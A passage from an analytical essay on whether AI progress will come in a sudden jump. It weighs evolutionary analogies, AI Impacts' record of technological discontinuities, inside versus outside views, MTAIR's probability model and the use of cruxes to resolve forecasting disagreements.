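Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that culture was a one-time gain. He grants that the more of the gap comes from large populations sharing knowledge, the less can come from better brains. But he thinks chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly to one another would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so culture needed better minds too. He also doubts that humans already have most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. We pass on knowledge through years of lessons, while AIs could copy complete skills, so he thinks we might be 1% of the way over the threshold.

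He admits that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might be worth more than going from a little to perfect accumulation. But he notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, even though people could already accumulate knowledge before it. This is a reason to expect large gains from AIs that share what they learn, but not necessarily sudden ones, since printing spread over decades and its effects took centuries.

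### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano explains the gap differently. Making technology and accumulating culture did little for a chimpanzee's chances of leaving descendants, so natural selection hardly favoured them. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years, and once these abilities helped with reproduction, progress looked sudden. Natural selection also doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge even if their group gains a lot. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to improve more steadily.

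AI Impacts similarly objects that it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids at surviving and getting along with their neighbours in the short term, which is what natural selection rewarded. The group thinks an engineer aiming for human-like success instead could probably have made a humanlike but somewhat less capable agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this, Yudkowsky replied that the change worked regardless of what natural selection was rewarding. Brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people were general enough to design a nuclear power station. A fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must therefore be able to improve a mind in many fields at once, and AI developers might find a similar one. Christiano's account explains why the change came late, but not why a slightly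 less general mind would have been nearly as useful.

That is a fair criticism, but Yudkowsky had already acknowledged a weakness in the case for rising returns in 2013. Selection for intelligence probably became much stronger in our lineage, since competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. He accepted that linear returns on much more selection could then have produced the large differences between humans and chimpanzees. The evolutionary record would look like acceleration even though each improvement was worth no more than the one before.

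Christiano also argues that there is a limit to how much the gap should raise anyone's belief in a threshold. Suppose that, before considering the gap, someone gives his account a 25% chance of being true and thinks the gap would certainly have appeared if it were true. The gap then had at least a 25% chance of appearing without a threshold in intelligence. Even if a threshold made the gap certain, the gap is at most four times as likely with a threshold as without one. Someone who began with a 20% belief in a threshold should therefore end with no more than 50%.

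If Christiano's account had only a 5% chance of being right, the limit would be a factor of 20, and the same person could reach 83%. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward evidence often deserve low probabilities, but 5% looks too low here because natural selection changes direction whenever an animal's way of life changes.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks why other animals lack language, teaching and good imitation. Its author gives a 45% chance that the main reason is that selection didn't directly favour these skills, as Christiano's account requires. The author gives a 40% chance that the skills are of little use to animals without better general and social abilities, and 15% that they are too complex for such animals to acquire. In either of the last two cases, some abilities become valuable or attainable only after others are in place, which could also happen in AI.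 The author calls these estimates very rough, but notes that altruism often evolved first among relatives, and that culture could have begun the same way if it had been useful.

### Would the same thing happen to AI?

Christiano's reply assumes that AI developers will notice simple improvements that natural selection missed. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* puts the chance at only about 30% that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. Developers may also train AI mainly on tasks that are easy to measure and overlook an ability that nobody tests.

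This standard is too strict, since developers only need to find most such changes before the changes become very valuable. Developers can also use an AI that lacks some abilities. As the same post acknowledges, people can make up for what the AI can't do, while an animal has to do everything for itself.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a vast difference in achievement opened up even though our ancestors' brains got only slightly bigger and better at each step. They suggest that the cause might have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of things that all had to be good enough. They concede that language, science and industry may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of all three from the beginning.

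This concession removes the best-supported candidate for a threshold. Training data already gave LLMs much of what humans gained by starting to accumulate knowledge, and LLMs can't gain it a second time. Yudkowsky and Soares can still appeal to a threshold that nobody has identified, but the chimpanzee comparison then provides much less guidance about what it is or when AI might reach it.

They also suggest that AI might need only a model three or four times larger. GPT-2, released in full in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and they cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. At that pace, an increase proportional to the one from a chimpanzee's brain to ours took about eight months, so there were nearly six in four years. The models improved enormously, but no single increase of that size produced a gap like the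 one between humans and chimpanzees.

Parameters aren't equivalent to neurons, and the critical size could be larger still, so the result is evidence against a general rule that tripling a mind's size transforms it. It provides little evidence about better algorithms, which Yudkowsky thinks mattered more. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. Developers have spent heavily on hardware, which leaves less room for a sudden gain from hardware alone.

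AI has also acquired abilities in a different order from evolution. In 2013, Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build AI at the level of Homo erectus and then another 90 to reach ours. Evolution took far longer to produce Homo erectus than to get from there to us, and he compared the remaining difference to icing on a cake. But LLMs could write essays before robots could find food in a forest as a chimpanzee does. It is hard to place LLMs on the evolutionary path, so we can't use the short distance from Homo erectus to us to estimate how much work remains.

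The gap between humans and chimpanzees also grew because, as Yudkowsky notes, our ancestors' genetic improvements couldn't spread to other primates. AI companies, however, can copy published methods and hire one another's researchers. One company could still make a sudden advance, but its rivals wouldn't have to discover it independently.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a related analogy. Evolution produced human learning, which then improved our abilities much faster than evolution could, and some people expect training to produce something inside an AI that similarly outpaces training. Pope argues that human progress was fast because culture removed a bottleneck in evolution. Before culture let people pass on large amounts of knowledge, almost everything an animal learned died with it. AI training has no such bottleneck, since the model keeps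 what it learns from one step to the next.

Pope's point is stronger for training than for what happens afterwards. What a model works out while doing a task is usually lost to other copies unless someone saves it or trains a model on it, so the model is somewhat like an animal that can't teach. A reliable way to share such discoveries among millions of copies might be the closest thing in AI to the beginning of cumulative culture. But AI developers already know about this limitation and have commercial reasons to reduce it before they can remove it completely.

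## How much should the record of other technologies count?

Human evolution is a single case, and people disagree about what happened in it. Technology offers many more. A forecaster can start with the base rate of sudden jumps across technologies, then ask whether an argument about the nature of intelligence is strong enough to justify a different estimate for AI.

### How often do technologies jump?

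People in this debate most often use the count from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They chose measures that these inventions might have affected and collected historical data on 38 of those measures.

The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress, as in the first section. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it was 95 years ahead of its trend. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called a jump robust if they judged that no plausible continuation of the trend would have produced it.

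Researchers found 88 jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress, in 20 of the 38 trends they examined. Only 14 of the jumps were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14.

| Event | Date | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message |
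| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
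| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts |

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress. This gives a starting estimate of about 1% for the chance that a particular measure of AI will make such a jump in the next ten years. The starting estimate for AI passing the human level during a jump is 14%, because that is the share of progress that happened during jumps. AI Impacts treats its figures as loose upper bounds for similar technologies, since it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even so, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, said that jumps had turned out to be more common than she used to think, though still not that common.

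Jumps in AI are awkward to measure in years of past progress. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, so a 62.5-metre pyramid was more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. An index of AI ability that doubled every year would have to rise about a thousandfold in one step to get ten years ahead of its trend, and by a factor of about 10^30 to get a hundred years ahead. So AI could make a jump that surprised everybody, even if it never made one that counts as large by this definition.

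### What did the large jumps have in common?

Many of the sudden jumps in other technologies didn't matter much. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. But its shells carried little explosive, and it was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city.

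Jumps of all sizes were most common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a large jump. Although six trends is a very small sample, this is some evidence that AI progress will be continuous, because general ability is much closer to the main point of AI than height is to the main point of a building.

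Growth also tended to be faster after a jump. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

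Four of the ten events set records for getting something across the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes then got faster every year, but none could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing speed jumped even though planes had been getting faster steadily for years.

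This looks a lot like the "uneven skills" argument, in which an AI's strengths count for little until it can do every part of a job. AI Impacts dismissed that argument in 2018, but said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. Its later data contain at least one good example of such a jump. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a plane that could fly only halfway to Ireland was no use to a transatlantic passenger, while an AI that can do half a job is very useful.

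### How strong would an argument have to be?

AI Impacts said in 2018 that it knew of no compelling argument that a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" would suggest. At the time, it considered the question open and had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. Given the later count, "extremely low" is hard to defend as a description of the 14% figure, though it still fits the 1% figure.

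The group also listed what would change its mind. Earlier sections covered several of these conditions, such as strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions. Another is evidence that recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people were already trying to improve. That would raise the base rate of jumps for AI in particular, and suggest that the many people who expect jumps have good reasons, even if they can't explain them well. The group would also reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some skill that matters everywhere, because AI would then overtake nearly everybody at about the same time.

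An argument has to favour a jump by about a hundred to one to raise its probability from 1% to 50%, but only by about six to one to raise it from 14% to 50%. The starting probability can therefore matter as much as the quality of the argument.

The nature of a technology can give strong reason to expect a jump, and the intercontinental missile is an example. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it has to start fast to go far. By Grace's rough calculation, one that crosses the Atlantic must travel at about 7,000 knots. Planes were far slower, taking about 14 hours between Moscow and New York, and rockets were improving faster than planes. Anyone who knew these facts could have forecast that the speed record would jump as soon as a missile had the range. The Soviet R-7 reached that range in 1957, cutting the trip to about 24 minutes and putting the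 record some 500 years ahead of the earlier trend.

That forecast relied on a measurable quantity, a known law connecting it to the outcome, and a calculable threshold. The arguments about intelligence in earlier sections rely on nothing comparable to any of these.

### Which cases are similar enough?

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of cases that a forecaster treats as similar. AI is an invention, a kind of software, a possible cause of faster economic growth, and a new way of thinking like the one evolution produced in humans. Software seems the obvious choice, but AI Impacts studied only two trends in AI, chess and image recognition. It found no jump of more than ten years in either, and it had only two years of earlier data for image recognition.

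Hanson prefers economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides the last two million years into three eras. The number of human hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times as fast at the first switch and 60 times as fast at the second. If a third switch had an effect in the same range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's own figure is a week to a month.)

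How likely is such a switch in the next 15 years? The answer depends on the unit as well as the class.

| Similar cases | Past frequency | Chance in the next 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 38 trends | One large, robust jump per 1,000 years | 1.5% |
| Hanson's eras, counted in years | Two switches in 2 million years | 0.0015% |
| Hanson's eras, counted in doublings | Two switches in 16 doublings | 12.5% |

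By Hanson's count, the hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry replaced it. The industrial economy has already doubled ten times, so he thinks another switch may be overdue. But two switches are a tiny sample, and in 2008 he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

The two classes also lead to forecasts of different events. AI Impacts' trends concern a jump in one measure of one technology. Hanson's eras suggest a break in the growth rate of the whole world economy, spread over a few years. He could therefore expect a dramatic break in the growth trend and still give less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate of that chance to be over 10%.

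Even people who agree on the reference class can disagree about the trend. As the first section explained, a single accelerating curve fits economic history fairly well, in which case Hanson's switches are not breaks. AI Impacts had the same problem with ships. If ship size was growing steadily, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships fit a hyperbola that goes to infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Shipbuilders apparently took another forty years to build a bigger ship.

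### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Taking the outside view means forecasting from a class of similar cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting from a model of how this particular case works. The outside view is often more accurate in everyday life. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have made better predictions by asking when they had finished the year before.

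Yudkowsky cites this experiment in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) to show that the method works for shopping because one year's is much like another's, and that it might not work for AI. He had already claimed, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that no past situation is similar enough to AI for an outside view, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. By 2010 there were three rival reference classes for the intelligence explosion. One blogger had grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He called this dispute "reference class tennis", and complained that whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled the right class all along.

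Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the same question in their 2008 debate. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them first on familiar matters, where there is plenty of evidence, and use only the ones that work there to think about remote ones.

Hanson's best example is a business plan, which he offered in answer to Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off. A company has studied many models of demand for its product, and sales stay low in about half of them and explode in the rest. An explosion would turn a million dollars into billions, so the company says it is a great investment even if the chance of one is only 0.1%. But very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models show it happening. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did explode, so no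 law forbids it. Hanson agreed, but said that being able to think up models with explosions tells us little about whether one will happen.

Yudkowsky's best example against the outside view, in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), is an argument from Plato. Plato argued that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death, and our souls must survive in the underworld. But one could equally compare a life to a candle, which burns out and doesn't light itself again the next day. We can't tell which comparison to trust from the resemblances alone, so we have to look at how living things work.

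Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moore's law. The data are consistent with progress depending on the passing of time, on rising investment, or on the efforts of researchers who think at a certain speed. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what would happen if computers did the research. Yudkowsky expected minds that ran a million times faster than ours to make faster progress, and said he would be "downright indignant" if they didn't. He called this approach the weak inside view, which means drawing "loose, qualitative conclusions" from causes, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

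Hanson denied that he was relying on surface resemblances. He argued that which similarities matter depends on what we want to know. A hammer's colour is irrelevant to how hard it hits, but matters if we want to hang it on the wall as decoration. He took his concepts from the economics of growth, where hundreds of researchers had tested them against data for decades. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers left out minds faster than human ones, which he considered the central issue.

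Hanson and Yudkowsky are each right about the other's weakness. Hanson's concepts are well tested, but on economies in which people did all the thinking. Yudkowsky's method addresses what is new about AI, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. That conclusion, that progress will speed up, is qualitative and would be true even if progress were fast but continuous. Predicting a discontinuity requires estimating how far progress will depart from a trend, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that anyone could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

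He also overestimated the need for causal understanding. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he mocked people who expected a neural network to think because it resembled a brain, and said nobody would succeed in designing an AI without being able to explain how its algorithm would produce intelligence. Developers have since built very capable AI from neural networks without being able to explain this. He was right that resembling a brain didn't prove a network would think, but the resemblance was better evidence than he allowed.

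### Testing an argument on known cases

In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson suggests looking for examples and checking which abstract claims apply to them. We can test an argument about discontinuities this way by restating it without mentioning intelligence, choosing a field where the outcome is known, and working out what should have jumped there if the argument were right.

Applied to other technologies, the argument for a simple core is roughly that progress jumps when one simple discovery solves a valuable problem. Penicillin should be an ideal test, since a single drug could cure syphilis, which killed many people. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from the disease. Deaths fell quickly around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. They already had a drug, nicknamed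 the "magic bullet", that seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.

So the general claim fails, at least in this case. A defender could reasonably reply that penicillin replaced something nearly as good, while nothing nearly as good as the core of intelligence exists. But then the simplicity of the core is no longer enough to support the argument, and the defender also has to show that LLMs are a poor substitute for the core.

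Applied to other technologies, the missing-part argument is that if a system works only when it is complete, progress jumps when the last part arrives. A telegraph cable that stops short of the far shore carries no messages, and the first transatlantic cable did bring a jump, putting the speed of a short message about 2,000 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first would have led to the wrong prediction on this measure.

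But the first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts also looked at a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information a system can carry per second multiplied by the distance, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. Anyone who used the missing-part argument to forecast a leap in communication as a whole would have been wrong. By analogy, the argument gives more reason to expect AI to gain a particular ability suddenly than to expect a leap in general ability.

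Two cases can't settle much, especially since people can choose cases that support the answer they want. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people who look for patterns in the history of technology choose the period and the measure to suit their story. A fair test would need a random sample of technologies and measures fixed in advance. AI Impacts didn't have such a sample either, and Grace lists it among the things she would still like to see.

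### When there is no precedent

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". The origin of life is an even harder case, because an observer who knew only the history of stars and rocks would have seen nothing that copied itself and would have put the base rate of living things at zero.

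Yudkowsky thought such an observer could have done better by reasoning about atoms, which behave the same way in a living cell as anywhere else. Engineers can do something like this when they design a new kind of spacecraft because they know how each part behaves. But people disagree about what the parts of intelligence are. In *The Outside View's Domain*, the character who argues Yudkowsky's side admits that perhaps neither view will work when a process is new and poorly understood.

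If AI has no close precedent, the low rate of sudden jumps in other technologies is much weaker evidence about AI, but this gives no reason to assume a higher rate. Without similar cases, we should be less confident about whether AI progress will jump, whichever answer we favor. People also claim far too often that their case is unlike all others, as investors did during the dot-com boom.

AI's own history is probably the most comparable record, since earlier AI systems are more like later ones than ships or pyramids are. That record is also much longer now than it was in 2008. But Yudkowsky's objection to relying on Moore's law applies here too, because until recently people did nearly all of the research behind AI's progress.

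## Can such an argument be taken apart and given a probability?

The record of other technologies gives a starting probability for a jump in AI, which arguments about intelligence can then raise or lower. It is hard to say how much a single sweeping claim should change that probability, but people can break the claim into smaller ones and judge them separately.

The simplest way to take such an argument apart and give it a probability starts with a list of the advances that AGI still needs. The next step is to estimate how capable a system would be with all but one of them. The last advance might cause a large jump if that system could do very little, but not if it could already do most of what an AGI could do.

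### A system with one thing missing

Stuart Russell's list of missing breakthroughs, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* quotes it, has four items:

- Language and common sense.
- Cumulative learning, which means building on earlier discoveries as human cultures do.
- Discovering hierarchy, which means finding useful large-scale actions. A person flying to a conference plans to get to the airport, and doesn't plan each movement of each muscle.
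- Managing mental activity, which means deciding what to think about next.

An AI that had everything except language would have to learn from experience what people can look up in a library. One that couldn't learn cumulatively might be brilliant but would never get further than it could in one sitting. One that couldn't discover hierarchy would lose track of any plan with more than a few steps, and one that couldn't manage its thoughts would waste most of them. Each sounds much more capable than the AI of 2020 and much less capable than an AGI. This slightly favours continuity, but it is only an intuition about machines nobody had built, and people who expect a jump have different intuitions.

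By late 2026 the test had become less hypothetical, because AI had made a lot of progress on most of the list. Language is the clearest case. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments and counts the actions it takes to complete each level, provides indirect evidence about hierarchy. In September, GPT-6 Astra was at least as efficient as people on this measure, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after AI could solve the environments.

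The evidence on managing mental activity is mixed. Choosing experiments requires deciding what is worth thinking about, and in *TasteVal* (2026) the best model beat human experts at choosing and designing them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Cumulative learning is probably the weakest of the four, since AI still relies heavily on notes and stored documents instead of real long-term memory.

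Today's AI is therefore fairly close to the imagined system that is good at everything on the list but one. It is useful, but it isn't an AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the missing-part argument, in which an AI without the last part can do almost nothing, but we can't infer from it how much the last part would add. The models that failed Hong's test might be slightly too weak at many things, in which case they will probably pass after a few more rounds of ordinary improvement. They might instead lack a single ability whose absence spoils otherwise excellent work, and supplying it could make a big difference all at once. Choosing between these explanations would require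 comparing today's AI with a complete AGI, which doesn't exist.

The test also applies to an item that has already arrived. LLMs learned language by reading, so their understanding and knowledge grew together over several generations of models. Someone in 2015 might instead have expected the first AI that understood language to quickly read every book in the world and gain all that knowledge at once. This is only one item, though, and the test can't detect an item that is missing from the list. If Byrnes is right that AI lacks the brain's main learning algorithm, a system could score well on all four of Russell's items and still have its largest improvement ahead of it.

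### How MTAIR turns analogies into a probability

MTAIR tried to handle many more claims at once. Its 2021 model starts with analogies between AI and things people know more about, and breaks each into claims. Each of the claims below, if true, would suggest that intelligence is easy to improve near the human level.

| Area | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Human evolution | Intelligence rose quickly in our ancestors without a large increase in selection for it |
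| The brain | The cortex has much the same structure throughout |
| Culture | The scientific method, a simple change in how people investigate things, greatly increased their power over nature |
| Machine learning | A few breakthrough papers receive an unusually large share of the citations |
| History of AI | General methods that use more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human expertise |

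For each claim, someone using the model must separately estimate how probable the claim is and how much more probable it would be in a world where intelligence is easy to improve than in one where it is hard. The second estimate is the claim's likelihood ratio. A formula called a naive Bayes classifier then combines the estimates into a probability that intelligence is easy to improve.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that we live in the easy world, and thinks the cortex would have a 60% chance of being uniform in the easy world and a 30% chance in the hard one. If they knew for certain that the cortex was uniform, their probability of the easy world would rise to 67%, and if they knew it wasn't, it would fall to 36%. If neuroscientists persuaded them that the cortex was 70% likely to be uniform, their probability would be 58%.

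The best feature of the method is that it separates the two questions, because people are often much surer of a fact than of its relevance. Experts on fossils may be confident that intelligence rose faster and faster in our lineage. But language came very late in human evolution and quite early in AI, so it isn't clear that the steps that were hard for evolution would also be hard for engineers. If the rise in our lineage would be equally probable whether or not AI progress will jump, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fossil evidence shouldn't change anyone's forecast, however confident the experts are.

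The model uses the result to help estimate how many breakthroughs AI still needs, along with how soon AGI is likely to arrive and what kind of AI it will be. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-entered knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and roughly ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer. It uses this history to set three ranges.

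| Breakthroughs still needed | Major paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 |

The next assumption in the model is that the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size, so the last one matters more if there are few of them. Suppose an AGI would score 1,000 times as high as current AI on some index. If two equal breakthroughs remain, each multiplies the score by about 32, which looks like a jump. Progress doesn't look much like a jump if ten remain and each doubles the score, or if a hundred remain and each adds about 7%.

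But breakthroughs may not be equal. Nine of the ten could each multiply the score by 1.3, or about tenfold altogether, while the tenth multiplies it by a hundred. People who believe in a simple core expect something like this, so for them the total number of breakthroughs isn't very informative. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson similarly calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough for the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind.

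It is also unclear what to count. Russell's four items would be "few" if they are ordinary breakthroughs and "intermediate" if they are paradigms. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that each might be a series of breakthroughs, and says that MTAIR hadn't settled on a definition. The "few" range also includes zero, which means that existing methods would lead to AGI with more computing power and minor adjustments. In that case no last breakthrough could cause a jump, and the question becomes whether an AI with slightly less computing power would be much less capable.

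The model deals with that question separately, but the evidence on it is poor. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hypothetical language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9%, in line with the trend, while the length of time over which it can plan increases from a day to a year. It goes from being able to write news articles to being able to run a company. Researchers have good data on how accuracy improves with computing power, but the language model's value changed because it could plan further ahead.

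Byrnes raised a more basic problem in a comment on the project. MTAIR asks whether machine learning shows that intelligence is easy to improve. He thought this combined two questions: whether one or a few big insights lead to AGI, and whether anybody has had them yet. People who think the insights have already come regard recent progress as proof that intelligence is easy to improve, while people who think they haven't regard today's methods as a dead end, like trying to reach the Moon by climbing taller trees. Both groups expect a fast takeoff, but they disagree about what machine learning shows.

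An example shows how much this can hide. Suppose rapid progress in machine learning has an 80% chance if researchers have already found the key insight, a 20% chance if the insight exists but nobody has found it, and a 50% chance if there is no such insight. If the first two possibilities are initially equally likely, rapid progress has a 50% chance whether or not a key insight exists. Seeing rapid progress should therefore not change anyone's belief that the insight exists, but it should make them think that, if it does, researchers are four times as likely to have found it as not. Whether they have found it is what matters for forecasting a future jump, because an insight that everybody already uses can't take them by surprise. MTAIR replied that its later modules deal with breakthroughs in more detail, and that a jump might not need a big insight, since a small adjustment to how a model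 is trained could be the missing part.

### Three arguments or one?

Arguments are easiest to combine using odds. Someone who gives a jump a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Each argument multiplies the first number by its likelihood ratio. If three independent arguments each have a ratio of 2, the odds become 8 to 9, which is about 47%. If the three are the same argument in different words, it should count only once, which makes the odds 2 to 9, or about 18%.

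This mistake is easy to make with arguments about intelligence. Three of Byrnes's points are that the cortex looks uniform, that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, and that one brain design can do every human job. All three are reasons to believe in one powerful learning algorithm, so they are not independent, even though they come from anatomy, genetics and economics. Someone convinced of such an algorithm by the first point should find the other two unsurprising and learn little from them. If the second point had a ratio of 1.5 given the first, and the third had a ratio of 1.2 given both, the probability would reach 29%.

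The classifier is "naive" because it ignores overlaps of this kind. It assumes that once we know whether intelligence is easy to improve, learning that one claim is true doesn't change the probability of another. This is a serious weakness in a model with many claims. Someone who treated six overlapping arguments as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would move from a probability of 10% to 88%. Arguments against a jump can overlap too. For example, the rarity of jumps in other technologies and the rarity of simple inventions that cause them should not be counted as two separate findings.

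Doctors can estimate the likelihood ratio of a medical test by counting. If 90% of sick people and 9% of healthy people test positive, the ratio is 10. Nobody can count worlds in which intelligence is easy to improve, so the ratios in this debate come from asking people how surprised they would be by a piece of evidence under each hypothesis. Two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether an argument's ratio is 1.5 or 3. Three independent arguments would raise a probability of 10% to 27% if each had a ratio of 1.5, and to 75% if each had a ratio of 3.

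An argument's likelihood ratio should also depend on how people came across it. If a clever advocate would have found an equally persuasive case for a jump even if none was coming, then hearing the case is hardly evidence. This is less of a problem for a fact the advocate had no control over, such as the size of the genome, though the advocate still chose whether to mention it.

The final number is therefore no more reliable than the guesses that went into it, and a forecast of 47% from such a calculation is too precise. The calculation is still worth doing because it makes people say whether they doubt a fact or its relevance, and it exposes arguments they have counted twice. It also shows how much evidence they would need to reach their conclusion. For example, going from 1% to 50% takes a combined ratio of about 100, which would require nearly seven independent arguments with a ratio of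 2 each, and the debate doesn't seem to contain that many.

### Looking for the crux

If the numbers come from personal judgement, we need to know why judgements differ. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of AGI for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that different definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They recommend bringing the disagreement into the open instead of pressing for a consensus, so that decision-makers can see whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

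One way to take such an argument apart is to look for cruxes, the claims that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. In double crux, a method the Center for Applied Rationality teaches, two people each list the claims their own view depends on. They then look for a claim on both lists that they disagree about, and discuss that instead of the original question. They may have to repeat this several times before they reach something they can check.

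A good crux is a question whose answer would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose Ann gives a discontinuity a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%. They consider whether a new training method will double some AI's score within a year. Ann thinks this is 60% likely. She would raise her estimate of a discontinuity to 90% if the score doubled and lower it to 15% if it didn't. Ben thinks the doubling is 10% likely, and would raise his estimate to 65% if it happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't. They are now 40 points apart. In a year, they will be 25 points apart if the score doubles and will agree if it doesn't.

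If Ann and Ben had given the doubling the same probability, they could not have expected the result to bring them closer. Each person's present belief is an average of what they would believe after each result, weighted by how likely they think that result is. If they use the same weights, the average gap between them afterwards is at least as large as the gap now. They therefore need a question whose answer matters to both of them and on which their predictions differ. Arguments about the nature of intelligence rarely provide one, because both sides often expect the same things to happen until shortly before AGI.

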